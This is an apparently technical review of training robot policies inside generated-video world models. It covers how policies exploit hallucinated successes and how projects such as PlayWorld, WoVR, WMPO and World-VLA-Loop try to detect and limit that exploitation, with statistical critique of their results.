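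Ross and Bagnell alternated between running the best policy under the current model and refitting the model to all the data so far. Half of each round's new samples came from that policy, and half came from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's demonstrations, so that the model also stayed accurate in the states good policies visit. They proved that this finds a nearly optimal policy if some available model fits the data well and the exploration covers what a good policy would do. They assumed a known cost function, whereas the humanoid's reward came from a classifier. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives theoretical reasons to doubt that repairs of this kind can remove every exploit.

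Other robot projects repair their models with less specialised recordings. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) run the robot's ordinary policy and fine-tune a video model on recordings of its successes and failures. They also keep training on the original footage to stop the model from overfitting to the new recordings. Jiang and colleagues also refine their world model as the policy changes, though less often. Running an ordinary policy reveals the model's errors in the situations that policy usually encounters. Training a policy to exploit the model is a more efficient way to find the errors that training would amplify, but it reveals only those the policy happens to find.

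An agent can search for a world model's errors without following the task's reward. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, developed signals that predict where a world model will fail, mostly in situations that its training data rarely covered. They then rewarded an agent for visiting those situations and trained the model on what the agent recorded there. With as few as 50 recorded runs, a pretrained model adapted to environments that weren't in its training data. These environments were simulators, where a bad movement does no damage. Such a search can find errors that no policy has exploited yet, but some of the recording time will go to errors that never affect a reward.

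### Exploring the model through a headset

Amigo and colleagues also had people look for weak regions in the world model. A person put on a virtual-reality headset, moved around inside the generated video and noted where it went wrong. The team then recorded more real footage of those situations and fine-tuned the model on it. They used a Pico headset with motion sensors for the humanoid and a Meta Quest 3 for the four-legged robot. People could control the model this way because it takes high-level movement commands, which are much easier to act out than a list of motor currents.

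People and policies should find different flaws. If the generated handle sometimes slipped out of a good grip, a policy seeking reward would avoid that grip, and its recordings might never show the fault. A person who knows how handles behave would notice it at once. But a person reaching naturally for the box may never think to hold an empty hand in a lifting pose away from it. The paper doesn't list what the headset sessions found or compare their usefulness with that of the exploiting policies.

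*UMI-WM* (2026) describes a similar headset interface for a two-armed robot. A person steered both grippers through a generated scene, approved the result, and had the physical robot carry out the same movements. The real sequence matched the generated one from the first approach to the end of the transport. A check like this could show whether a weak spot found through a headset is really an error, but it tests only one path at a time.

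### A loophole that new footage cannot close

The cube-pushing robot, trained with PPO, kept approaching the cube and backing away to collect small rewards. The same repair, fine-tuning the world model on footage of the real robot doing this, would not have closed the loophole, because the footage would have matched the generated video.

Recordings can help repair a reward model if someone labels them correctly, and Amigo and colleagues describe their search as covering errors in both the world model and the reward model. But the only fix they report for the cube task is giving PPO longer practice episodes. This did not remove the loophole, because longer episodes also leave more time to collect small rewards. DMO, trained with the same reward, pushed the cube into the goal even with the shorter episodes.

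So the algorithm affects which flaws a policy exploits. This limits what we can conclude from the humanoid repairs, because a model that DMO no longer exploits may still contain errors that PPO would exploit, or that DMO would find from another random start.

### Eight lifts in ten

The table gives the results on the real robots, with ten trials per entry. Every policy except the imitation policies was trained entirely inside a world model.

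| Task | DMO | Imitation | PPO | Smaller model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid lifts the box | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot pushes the cube | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Tabletop arm positions a T-shaped block | 9 | – | 1 | 0 |

The imitation policy never pushed the cube all the way into the goal, so its six successes with the cube are trials in which it brought the cube close. PPO's score with the T-shaped block rises to four if the block only has to pass through the right position and not stop there.

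Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals of 49% to 94% for 8 successes in 10, 40% to 89% for 7, and 2% to 40% for 1. DMO's lead over PPO on the box is therefore convincing, but its lead over imitation could easily be luck. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with 70% takes about 356 trials of each. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, recommends at least 100 trials per policy for comparisons on a single task.

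The project page of Amigo and colleagues also has a video of the humanoid lifting the box ten times in a row. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time would do this in about 11% of ten-lift runs, so the video is consistent with the table. But a video chosen for display is weaker evidence than a planned set of trials.

The imitation policy for the box learned from 231 demonstrations, or about 43 minutes of recordings, compared with nearly 21 hours for the repaired world model. Imitation did about as well on this task with far less data, though ten trials allow only a rough comparison. Training in the model had a clearer advantage with the cube. When the cube was out of view, the imitation policy just backed up, but the DMO policy returned to the goal area and turned a full circle until it saw the cube. Turning until the wanted object appears could be an exploit in a generated world, but on the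 real robot this search found a real cube.

PPO succeeded with the box only once, but this is weak evidence of exploitation because PPO may have learned too little. Inside the world model, it earned reward more slowly than DMO, even with 25 million practice frames to DMO's 4 million.

### Did the repairs work?

The final policy lifted the box eight times in the real world, so it can't have relied mainly on making the box jump. These lifts don't show that the repairs were responsible, because the paper gives no real-world success rate for a policy trained before them. The repairs would have been essential if such a policy never lifted the box, but would have made little measurable difference if it lifted the box 7 times in 10.

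The extra recordings also made the data set 27% larger, which might have helped regardless of what they contained. A fair comparison would require training one policy in the original model, a second in the repaired model and a third in a model given 4.4 more hours of ordinary play. Kieto ran part of this test in his battle game by training the same policy in the old and the repaired copy.

Amigo and colleagues report comparisons only for other parts of the method, such as removing the large model or no longer fine-tuning the small one during training. Guo and colleagues separate their gains more carefully. Success on their real tasks rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy, and they credit 11.6 of those points to the generated rollouts. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced their loop in a simulator and measured success over 100 episodes at every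 stage, which is much easier there than on a humanoid.

The evidence that the exploits disappeared is a set of example rollouts in which Amigo and colleagues ran the same exploiting policy in the original and repaired models. In the repaired model, the box no longer jumps or slides. This shows that fine-tuning corrected the model's predictions for these movements. But the repaired model had trained on recordings of exploiting policies, so the examples provide little evidence about movements it has not been corrected on.

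Each new round of training is a better test, because it is also a new search for exploits. If each of the seven rounds began with a policy that had found one, six repairs were not enough to prevent exploits. The paper reports no such search after the seventh repair. One way to run it would be to train several new policies in the final model, with different random starts and algorithms, and count the rollouts in which the box moves without being touched. If 300 rollouts contained no such case, the true rate for those policies would probably be below 1%.

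### Running a known exploit on hardware

Amigo and colleagues conclude that their method allows training "without risking hardware damage or unsafe behaviors". That is true of practice inside the world model, but the repair loop runs a policy on the real robot because the policy has learned something false about the physical world. The jumping box exploit is mild because the robot only holds out an empty hand. An exploit in which the generated hand passed through the table would be worse, since the real hand would hit the table.

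The set-up reduces the risk somewhat, because the policy moves only part of the body and limits on how far a joint can move at each step rule out the most violent commands. An operator can also watch the generated rollout before letting the robot repeat it, much as the person in *UMI-WM* approved a sequence first. But the operator would be judging the danger from a video known to be wrong about contact. Replaying the arm's movements in a conventional simulator would be a useful second check, because the simulator could detect a collision with the table even if it modelled the soft handle badly.

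Screening also limits the repair, because if the team refuses to run the most dangerous exploits, the world model gets no footage of them and will continue to reward them. Running the movement more slowly or padding the table might provide some of the missing footage at less risk, although the model can't learn everything about a fast collision from a slow one.

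## PlayWorld and the question of how much exploitation harms a real robot

Amigo and colleagues recorded their robot's failures after a policy had learned to exploit the world model. In a Princeton project released in March 2026, Yin and colleagues tried to include failures in the footage before any policy trained on it. They also took policies that had exploited a world model and ran them on a real robot, where some still worked well.

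### Why demonstrations lead to hallucinated success

*PlayWorld* attributes hallucinated success mainly to the shortage of failures in demonstrations. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, uses the term "optimism bias" and gives an example in which the instruction stated that the robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. The carton kept its shape throughout, so nothing in the video looked wrong.

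A larger test points to the same weakness. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* compared generated video with a simulator's replay of the same 1,750 movement sequences from the same starting states. Six models trained on expert demonstrations all did worse on movements outside those demonstrations. Their error rose by 2 to 5 centimetres, on a measure that combines the arm's position and angle with a penalty for broken-looking video. Training on a wider range of movements reduced the overall error of Ctrl-World, which Yin and colleagues started from, from 3.8 to 2.9 centimetres. But the test tracks the arm and not the objects, so it doesn't show how often a model turns a missed grasp into a successful one.

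### Thirty hours of play

To collect failures with little human effort, Yin and colleagues had a robot play by itself. A vision-language model generated short instructions based on what was on the table, such as putting the carrot in the white bowl or dragging the towel across the table. An existing vision-language-action policy, π0.5-DROID, attempted each one. If an object ended up outside a taped square on the table, the next instruction was to move it back towards the centre, so nobody had to tidy up between attempts. The robot could run overnight without supervision, and it missed grasps, knocked objects over and dropped them.

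This produced 30 hours of recordings with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, a block and a cube, and a towel. Yin and colleagues considered sending the robot wherever the world model was least certain, much as Hansen and Wang did in simulators. They decided against it because the uncertainty estimates would change with every model update, which could make a real robot's behaviour unstable and hard to monitor.

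Even in play data, most clips show an arm moving through empty space or doing something routine. Yin and colleagues therefore sorted the clips into five groups by how typical they were. At the start of training, half the samples came from the most typical group. By the end, a tenth did, and half came from the two rarest groups.

### What the play data improved

The main test of prediction quality used 533 recorded clips, mostly from more than 20 robot policies. People sorted the clips into six categories. Each model received a clip's opening frames and the recorded movements and had to generate the remaining frames. The table gives the average squared pixel error, where lower is better.

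| What happened in the clip | Trained on demonstrations | Trained on robot play, with extra weight on rare events | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 280 | 265 | −5% |
| Missed grasp | 281 | 264 | −6% |
| Object slides | 341 | 250 | −27% |
| Object slips | 325 | 244 | −25% |
| Object deforms | 429 | 350 | −18% |
| Collision | 354 | 296 | −17% |

Hallucinated success should show up most clearly in missed grasps, yet scores for missed grasps improved hardly more than scores for successes. This may be a flaw in the measure, because a carrot covers few pixels whether it is in the gripper or on the table. Yin and colleagues ranked hallucinated success as the baseline models' most common failure by looking at the videos, and they give no count.

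The sheer amount of footage doesn't explain the improvement, although the demonstrations covered only six hours. Six hours of robot play already helped, and models trained on human-collected footage gained little from more of it. Variety alone was not enough either. When people played freely with the objects, the resulting model predicted policies' success worst of all and often generated blurry video. Yin and colleagues suspect that the variety has to match what policies actually do. (The humanoid's world model had also learned from play data, and the box still jumped.)

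*WorldSample* (2026), which combines practice on a real robot with practice in a world model, supports the same conclusion. Tuning the world model on demonstrations alone improved it little, while adding the policy's own attempts improved it greatly.

In a second test, Yin and colleagues checked whether the model could predict how often a policy would succeed. They ran each of 18 policies 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in every world model. Success rates in the play-trained model correlated with the real ones at 0.88, higher than for any baseline. With 18 policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.95. As in the earlier correlation tests, none of these policies had trained inside the model.

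Adding failures to the footage could also make a model too pessimistic. A model that always predicted failure would never hallucinate a success, but it would also miss every real one. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), adding fresh policy failures to the training data reduced a model's optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that really succeeded. Optimism also fell when the researchers labelled every altered replay a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. PlayWorld's model seems to have avoided this problem, since its video of successes became slightly more accurate.

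### Training on a carrot and a towel

Yin and colleagues then trained policies inside the play-trained model on two tasks, taking a carrot out of a bowl and folding a towel. Each starting policy was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement by refining it in steps, and had learned from only five to ten demonstrations. They froze this policy and used a method called DSRL to train a small network to choose the noise. The network can therefore steer the robot only towards movements that the frozen policy can already produce.

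The reward came from a model that estimates how far the task has progressed:

reward for a step = estimated progress after it − estimated progress before it.

A robot that approaches the carrot and then retreats loses nearly everything it gained, so the cube-pushing robot's trick for collecting small rewards wouldn't work here. False video would still be rewarded, because the estimate rises even if the carrot jumps out of the bowl by itself. Yin and colleagues also tried using vision-language models as judges, as in World-Gymnast, but found that the models' wrong verdicts often destabilised training.

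The policy's success rate on the real robot rose by up to 65%, measured over 20 trials for each saved version. This almost certainly means percentage points, or 13 more successes out of 20, because no two counts up to 20 have a ratio that rounds to 1.65. A change of that size is about four standard errors, so luck in the trials can't explain it. It is less clear what the gain is measured against, because the abstract describes an improvement in the policy, but the main text compares training in PlayWorld with training in the baseline model, where real success fell.

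The improved policies handled starting positions that neither the demonstrations nor the practice had included, and they learned to recover from mistakes, for example by scooping. In an appendix, Yin and colleagues credit some of this to variety in the generated video. The same movements can lead to slightly different futures each time, so the policy practises on several. Ha and Schmidhuber claimed a similar benefit for a higher temperature in Doom, though PlayWorld's variety comes from the model as trained. Yin and colleagues do not compare it with a less varied version.

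### Exploits that did no harm

The baseline model, trained on demonstrations, gave smaller improvements and then became unstable. According to the main text, the policy tried to "hack" the world model when the video depicted failures incorrectly, and real success rates fell. However, the appendix reports that in several baseline runs, the policy partly settled on movements that earned high rewards in the video but were poor or senseless in reality, and that these policies often still transferred well to the real robot.

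As an explanation, Yin and colleagues hypothesize that training may teach a policy useful things and nonsense at the same time. If the nonsense concerns situations that arise only through a hallucination, the real robot never encounters them and so never acts on the nonsense.

Suppose, for example, that a policy grasps a carrot successfully 60% of the time. When a grasp fails in the world model, the policy waves its empty gripper, and 90% of the time the carrot appears in it. The policy's success rate in the model is then 60% + 40% × 90% = 96%. On the real robot the waving does nothing, but the grasp had already failed, so the policy still succeeds 60% of the time. The 36-point gap comes entirely from exploitation, yet the robot performs no worse. In the earlier example of the lifting pose, by contrast, the false movement replaced the real grasp, and real success fell to zero.

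Even the waving can hold the policy back, because it leaves little incentive to improve. If the policy learned to grasp successfully 80% of the time, real success would rise by 20 points, but success in the model would rise only from 96% to 98%. The policy would also have little reason to learn a real recovery such as scooping. So an exploit can leave the policy no worse than when it started and still prevent much of the improvement that training could have achieved.

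The hypothesis also has a weakness. The movement that triggers a hallucination usually begins in an ordinary situation, even though the situation that follows may never occur on the real robot. If the policy has learned to prefer a sloppy grasp because the video shows it working, the real robot will make that grasp. And one small network chooses the noise in every situation, so training on false situations can change the noise it chooses in real ones.

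*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* suggests that a policy might also improve despite bad predictions because generated video shows it more varied pictures, even if the consequences of its movements are wrong. Nobody has tested which explanation fits the baseline runs. A direct test would be to find when the video first goes wrong in each generated rollout and check whether training changed the policy's movements before that moment or only after it.

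The appendix and the main text can both be right. A policy could first improve by learning something real, then get worse as the exploit spreads to situations that matter. The appendix reports that with prolonged training, policies kept improving in the model while their real-world success fell, especially when they returned repeatedly to a few imagined situations with high rewards.

Still, "often transferred well" is imprecise. The appendix doesn't report how many runs there were, how much each policy exploited the model, or how often those policies succeeded on the real robot. Twenty trials could also be too few to detect moderate harm. If an exploit lowered real success from 60% to 40%, the difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors.

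### Stopping early

Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early and keeping the policy close to its starting point, but they report no experiment that tests either recommendation. They suggest using trials on the real robot to decide when to stop, because the score in the model keeps rising.

Real trials are noisy, however. If a policy's true success rate stays at 60% and researchers test it 20 times after each stage of training, its measured rate will drop by ten points or more between two successive tests about 31% of the time, purely by chance. A rule that stopped training at the first such drop would often stop it for no reason. Choosing the saved version with the highest score instead tends to overestimate that version's success rate. If ten versions all truly succeed 60% of the time, the highest score will be around 77% on average, so the chosen version needs new trials before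 anyone reports its success rate.

Ten tests of 20 trials each require 200 runs on the robot, which is manageable for a task with a carrot and a bowl but slow for a longer one. Tests also have to be frequent enough to catch a good policy before it collapses. Kieto's policy collapsed within four to six updates, so testing every ten updates could have missed the good version. Yin and colleagues often saw better behaviour within the first 10 to 20 practice episodes, which makes an early test worthwhile. Testing adds less work when the robot is already practising on hardware, as in *WorldSample*, because the regular attempts can also serve as tests.

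Stopping training early limits the damage from an exploit but doesn't remove the error that makes it possible. It also works only if the policy learns something useful before it learns the exploit. If it learns the exploit first, the best version of the policy may be the one from before training.

### Staying close to the starting policy

The other remedy adds a penalty for departing from the starting policy, as Hafner and colleagues did in Minecraft. With the usual form of this penalty, based on the KL divergence, full training leads to a simple result:

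new share of a movement ∝ starting share × exp(success in the model ÷ *β*),

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy uses an ordinary grasp 98% of the time, with a success rate of 60% in the model and in reality. It uses a better grasp 1% of the time, with a rate of 80% in both. It makes a false movement in the remaining 1%, which succeeds 90% of the time in the model and never in reality.

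| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Ordinary grasp | Better grasp | False movement | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98% | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 6% | 16% | 52% |
| 0.05 | 18% | 10% | 73% | 18% |

A strong penalty suppresses both the false movement and the better grasp, so the policy learns almost nothing, while a weak one lets the false movement dominate. The penalty depends only on how unusual a movement is for the starting policy, not on whether it works, so it protects best against movements that policy almost never makes. If the starting policy had made the false movement one time in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a penalty strength of 0.1 would have kept it below 0.2%.

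This protection may not work well against hallucinated success. A grasp that closes a centimetre beside the carrot differs little from a good one, and a policy trained on fewer than ten demonstrations probably makes such misses often. If the model shows these misses as successes, the policy can exploit it without changing much from its starting point.

The baseline runs support this doubt. The method that froze the diffusion policy and trained only the choice of noise already kept every movement within what the starting policy could produce, yet the policies still found exploits. Adding a penalty might have slowed them down. Kieto's single run with a penalty avoided the collapse, but his policy had collapsed by giving up fighting. A penalty can prevent such a large change in behaviour much more easily than it can prevent a slightly careless grasp.

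## WoVR and the control of hallucinated success

In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a robot arm's grasp succeeds in the generated video, but the same movements fail in reality. Stopping training early or penalising departures from the starting policy limits how far training can push the policy towards such movements. WoVR, which Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026, instead changes how the policy practises. It is designed on the assumption that the world model will hallucinate, and is meant to keep the policy out of the stretches of video where hallucination is most likely.

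WoVR has three safeguards. The first real frame of an attempt always stays in the world model's context window. Some attempts start from a recorded moment just before the decisive contact. Halfway through training, the world model learns from new recordings of the improved policy.

### The first real frame as an anchor

Jiang and colleagues adapted Wan2.2, a public video generator with about 5 billion parameters, to take robot movements as input instead of text. The adapted model generates video in short chunks, using the first frame of the attempt and the four most recent frames for each chunk. After the first chunk, the four recent frames are generated and can drift, but the first frame is always a real image that shows the layout of the table and what each object looks like. By contrast, World-Gymnast's model loses its starting image partway through a rollout.

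Like GameNGen's developers, Jiang and colleagues also added slight noise to the recent frames during training. They left the first frame clean.

The WoVR paper tested the anchor and the noise on 24 recordings from the robot simulator LIBERO. Over 512 frames, the full model scored 0.091 on LPIPS, where lower is better. The score was 0.133 without the anchor and 0.099 without the noise. In example clips from the reduced versions, the scene drifted and objects disappeared.

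The anchor probably does less to prevent false grasps, because a frame from the start of the attempt shows that there is a bowl on the table but not whether the gripper has just lifted it.

### Starting close to the decisive contact

A robot may make a long approach before grasping an object. If the world model generates the whole approach, errors build up before the gripper closes. If each chunk of video had a 3% chance of containing an error, 46% of rollouts would contain one after 20 chunks, compared with 14% after five.

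Jiang and colleagues therefore start some rollouts partway through a recorded attempt. For each task, they choose a time step just before the original policy usually gets into trouble. They give the world model five real frames, the first of the recording and the four leading up to the chosen step, and the policy takes over from there. In an ordinary rollout, the model starts with five copies of the first frame. In their illustration, a rollout from the beginning wrongly shows a failed attempt succeeding, while one that starts near the critical moment correctly shows it failing.

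WoVR's training formula gives each movement in these short rollouts more weight. WoVR uses GRPO, which also trained World-Gymnast's policy, but divides each rollout's contribution by the number of steps up to the first detected success. This suits rollouts that start near the contact, but it also favours early false successes. If a false success appears after 20 steps and a real one takes 100, each movement leading to the false one counts five times as much.

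A late start reduces drift, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a bound on how long rollouts can safely be. But a late start doesn't correct an error in the contact. If the world model shows a near miss as a successful grasp, the mistake can appear in the first generated chunk, right after five real frames. Starting there would give the policy more practice at exploiting the mistake. The humanoid's jumping box could be an error of this kind, since the box moved as soon as the hand took up its pose.

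One starting point per task is also too few for a task with several stages. If a policy completes each of four stages 70% of the time, only 34% of its full attempts reach the last stage, and those attempts contain the most drift. WoVR+, an October 2026 follow-up by Jiang and colleagues, starts rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of every stage and rewards the policy for completing that stage. On a real robot, success at a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30% to 75%.

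WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Independent random changes to successive movements make the arm jitter, and jitter makes the world model's predictions worse. Jiang and colleagues instead apply the same random change to a whole series of movements, so the arm tries a different path but still moves smoothly.

### One update for a changed policy

The third safeguard deals with the policy's drift away from the recordings. Jiang and colleagues first train the world model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy in LIBERO. They improve the policy inside that model, run it in LIBERO for another 1,000 attempts and train the world model further on the results. They then continue training the policy in the updated model.

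Amigo and colleagues started a new policy after each repair of their world model. WoVR updates its model once and keeps the same policy, so practice in the corrected model has to remove any false movements the policy learned in the first half of training.

Jiang and colleagues plotted the policy's success inside the world model against its success in LIBERO. Before the update, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged. The two curves moved closer after the update. Jiang and colleagues interpreted the earlier gap as over-optimism caused by hallucination, which is consistent with model exploitation. However, the curves may not be fully comparable because some practice rollouts start partway through the task.

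### Results from 2,500 attempts per suite

In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had already trained robot policies with GRPO inside a video model. Jiang and colleagues used that method as their main comparison. A third policy trained directly in LIBERO, the simulator that stands in for reality here. Each method could use up to 2,500 attempts in LIBERO for each suite of ten tasks. The table gives success rates in LIBERO for policies that first learned from one demonstration per task.

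| Suite | Imitation only | Direct training | WMPO | WoVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% | 66.6% | 67.8% | 84.2% |
| Object | 36.4% | 45.2% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| Goal | 48.2% | 52.2% | 56.6% | 77.4% |
| Long | 13.8% | 14.6% | 13.8% | 35.8% |
| Average | 40.5% | 44.6% | 50.9% | 69.5% |

WMPO did not improve success on the long tasks, where drift has the most time to build up. WoVR raised success on them by 22 points, but its policy still failed almost two attempts in three. Policies that started from the full set of demonstrations had less room to improve, and their average success rose from 88.1% to 96.0% with WoVR and to 92.4% with WMPO.

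Direct training did poorly because GRPO uses up attempts quickly, not because LIBERO is worse for training than generated video. In a similar experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that training was steadier with large batches of at least 512 attempts per update. At that rate, 2,500 attempts allow only four updates. A world model trained on the same attempts can generate as many new ones as the computing budget permits.

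### Which safeguard contributed most

Jiang and colleagues removed the model update and the late starts in turn and trained new policies on two of the suites.

| Version of WoVR | Average success, Spatial and Object |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 50.0% |
| No update, 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| No update, 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| Update, but every rollout starts at the beginning | 79.7% |
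| Full system | 82.5% |

The update contributed more than late starts did. With the same number of attempts, recordings of the improved policy raised the success rate 5.0 points more than extra recordings of the original policy did. Late starts added 2.8 points. All the success rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test attempts per suite. If so, the gain from the update is about 2.8 standard errors and the gain from late starts is about 1.6, so the gain from late starts could be luck.

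Both gains are small compared with the 25.8 points the policy gained with only 1,500 attempts and no update. WMPO averaged 66.6% on these two suites, so WoVR was 10.9 points ahead even without the update. If late starts account for about three of those points, most of the rest may come from the video model, which is nearly four times the size of WMPO's and includes the anchor. Jiang and colleagues measured only the anchor's effect on video quality and trained no policy without it, so its effect on success is unknown.

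Late starts may also help in a way unrelated to hallucination, by giving the policy more practice at the hardest part of the task. Training with late starts directly in LIBERO, where there is no drift, could separate the two effects. If the gain were just as large there, it would come from the extra practice.

### Results on two real arms

Jiang and colleagues also tested WoVR on two real robot arms, with three tasks on each and 30 trials per task. On the Franka Panda, a precise research arm, average success rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. The largest gain was in putting a banana on a plate, from 36.7% to 86.7%. On the AgileX Piper, whose position readings are less accurate, average success rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO.

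The lead over WMPO is about 2.4 standard errors on the Panda and 1.6 on the Piper, so only the Panda lead is fairly secure. A second policy, π0.5, also improved on the Piper, from 34.4% to 56.7%.

These gains came without the safeguard that contributed more in LIBERO, which was updating the world model with new recordings halfway through training. Collecting those recordings on the real arms would have taken too long, so Jiang and colleagues trained the world model once. To vary its training data, they recorded the imitation policy at several stages of training, including early versions that made different mistakes. On the Panda, this took 120 recordings per task.

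The trained policies also made fewer of the imitation policies' common mistakes. The Panda's imitation policy often opened the gripper too early and dropped a slice of bread, or kept it closed after reaching the toaster. After practice in the model, it did both much less often. Better timing is a real skill, but the policy could still have learned other habits that work only in the model.

### WMPO's whole trials

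To prevent reward hacking, Zhu and colleagues generated each attempt from start to finish. They argue that an accurate reward is hard to define for a short clip, because a gripper near an object may look like progress even if the grasp is about to fail. WMPO therefore gives a single reward, 1 or 0, for the whole attempt.

This is compatible with WoVR's late starts, because a rollout that starts late can still run to the end of the task. The reward still depends on the outcome, and only the approach comes from a recording. WMPO generates the approach as well, so its rollouts have accumulated more drift by the time contact begins.

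WMPO's second measure is to fine-tune the world model on the policy's own attempts. The model first learned from a large public collection of robot recordings, most of them successful. Zhu and colleagues report that without the policy's attempts, the model predicted failures unreliably. They also alternated between collecting new recordings and further training, which steadily improved success on a block-stacking task.

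In another simulator, Mimicgen, WMPO raised average success on four tasks from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. Its policy also learned to recover from a mistake. When a square part with a hole hit the edge of the peg it was meant to slide onto, the imitation policy kept pushing down, but the WMPO policy lifted the part, realigned it and tried again. On a real robot, with 5 millimetres of clearance, success at this task rose from 53% to 70% over 30 trials, a gain of only about 1.3 standard errors.

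A small network classifies each attempt as a success or a failure. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its success labels that are correct with the share of real successes it detects, was above 0.95 on every task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network effectively mitigates reward hacking, but even an accurate classifier offers no protection when the generated video falsely shows success.

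The network also scores many overlapping clips, and a single high score passes the whole attempt. If each clip from a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly passing, an attempt with 200 clips would pass 18% of the time. The high F1 score suggests this was not a large problem in the tests, but it could become one if the policy learned to produce a brief misleading moment in the video.

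Zhu and colleagues show one failure that their world model missed. On the real robot, the part got stuck on the peg. The generated video was accurate until the last frame but did not show the part getting stuck. The researchers call such cases relatively rare in their test recordings but give no count. Those cases don't show how often the model misses failures by a policy trained inside it.

### World-VLA-Loop's near misses

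The third project, *World-VLA-Loop*, focuses more on which failures to train on. The world model learns little about grasping from a robot that waves its arm far from a cup. An attempt that narrowly misses the cup is more useful because it looks almost like a success, so the model has to learn which small differences matter. The team collected 35,000 recordings of successes and failures from a simulator, then added roughly 50 successes and 50 near misses for each new task.

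WoVR tested its model by giving it recorded movements and checking whether the generated attempt ended in the same outcome as the recording. The outcomes matched 88.5% of the time across eight tasks with 50 attempts each. On three of these tasks, a version trained without near misses matched 60%, 66% and 54% of the time, compared with 92%, 90% and 90% for the full model. If half the test attempts were failures, a model that showed every attempt as a success would score 50%, which is not far below the version without near misses.

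Training the model to predict the reward along with the frames also helped. Without this, the match rates on the same three tasks were 68%, 70% and 80%.

On two real tasks, the team alternated between improving the policy and the world model. The table gives successes in 30 trials.

| Task | Imitation only | After the first round | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
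| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

After the first round, the policy for the cube had learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. *World-VLA-Loop* calls this reward hacking but attributes it to a world model that got the spatial details of the movement wrong, so it is model exploitation in the usual sense. The team added recordings of this policy, including its failures, to the training data and updated the world model. They then started again from the original imitation policy and trained it in the updated model, so it did not inherit the false movement. The resulting policy pushed the cube more precisely.

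Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 to 31 out of 60 after two rounds, which is too large an increase to be luck. The second round added 8 of those successes, or about 1.5 standard errors, so it is less certain that repeating the cycle helps. The team left out tasks longer than about 300 frames because the video became too blurry.

### What a higher success rate can hide

All three projects rely mainly on success rates measured outside the world model, which are only indirect evidence that exploitation became rarer. Suppose that before training, 40% of a policy's attempts really succeed and another 10% only look successful in the video, and that after training these figures are 70% and 15%. Real successes have increased, but so have false ones, and half of the remaining failures now earn a reward.

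The cube task is a real example. Successes rose from 8 to 12 after the first round, although the policy had learned to exploit the model. (A rise of 4 in 30 could be luck, but success at least did not collapse.)

A very high success rate limits how much a policy could be exploiting the generated video. WoVR's best policies succeeded in 98.8% of attempts on two LIBERO suites. If they behaved the same way in the generated video, at most 1.2% of their attempts there could have been false successes. On the long tasks, the policy trained from one demonstration succeeded in 35.8% of attempts, so the same reasoning gives a limit of 64.2%.

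*World-VLA-Loop* gives another kind of limit on the harm from exploitation, by comparing practice in generated video with practice in LIBERO itself. Policies that practised in video averaged 95.7% success over six tasks, while training in LIBERO gave about 98.6% over the suites that contain those tasks. All the world model's errors together, exploited or not, seem to have lowered success by only about three points. But the six tasks were fairly easy, as imitation alone succeeded 83% of the time.

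None of the three papers counts hallucinated successes before and after training. The curves from Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they compare overall rates, not individual false successes. The match rate in *World-VLA-Loop* combines false successes with false failures. With equal numbers of successes and failures in the test, an 11.5% error rate could mean that the model turned anywhere from 0% to 23% of failures into successes. The match rate also comes from attempts in the project's own data set, not from a policy that had practiced in the model.

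Jiang and colleagues could easily check for false successes by replaying in LIBERO attempts that succeeded in the world model. They could take 500 from early in training, 500 from just before the update and 500 from the end, and count how many in each group fail. Repeating this for the versions without late starts or without the update would show whether each safeguard made false successes rarer or improved the policy in some other way.

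## HaWMPO and other ways to discount predictions that may be wrong

WoVR controls where a rollout starts and which frames the world model can consult, but it doesn't check whether a particular stretch of video is wrong. Other methods estimate how reliable each prediction is and reduce the reward where the estimate is poor. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trace this idea to MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020 that trained policies from fixed sets of recordings. MOReL kept the policy away from regions where its world model was uncertain. MOPO subtracted a penalty:

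penalised reward = predicted reward − *λ* × estimated uncertainty,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

The robot in the earlier example can use an ordinary grasp, which succeeds 60% of the time, or a false lifting pose, which succeeds 90% of the time in the model but never in reality. Suppose the estimated uncertainty is 0.1 for the grasp and 0.5 for the pose. With *λ* at 0.5, the pose still scores higher, 0.65 against 0.55. With *λ* at 1, the grasp scores higher, 0.50 against 0.40. The scores are equal when *λ* is 0.75, because *λ* times the difference in uncertainty then equals the difference in predicted reward. If the estimated uncertainty is the same for both methods, no value of *λ* reverses the choice.

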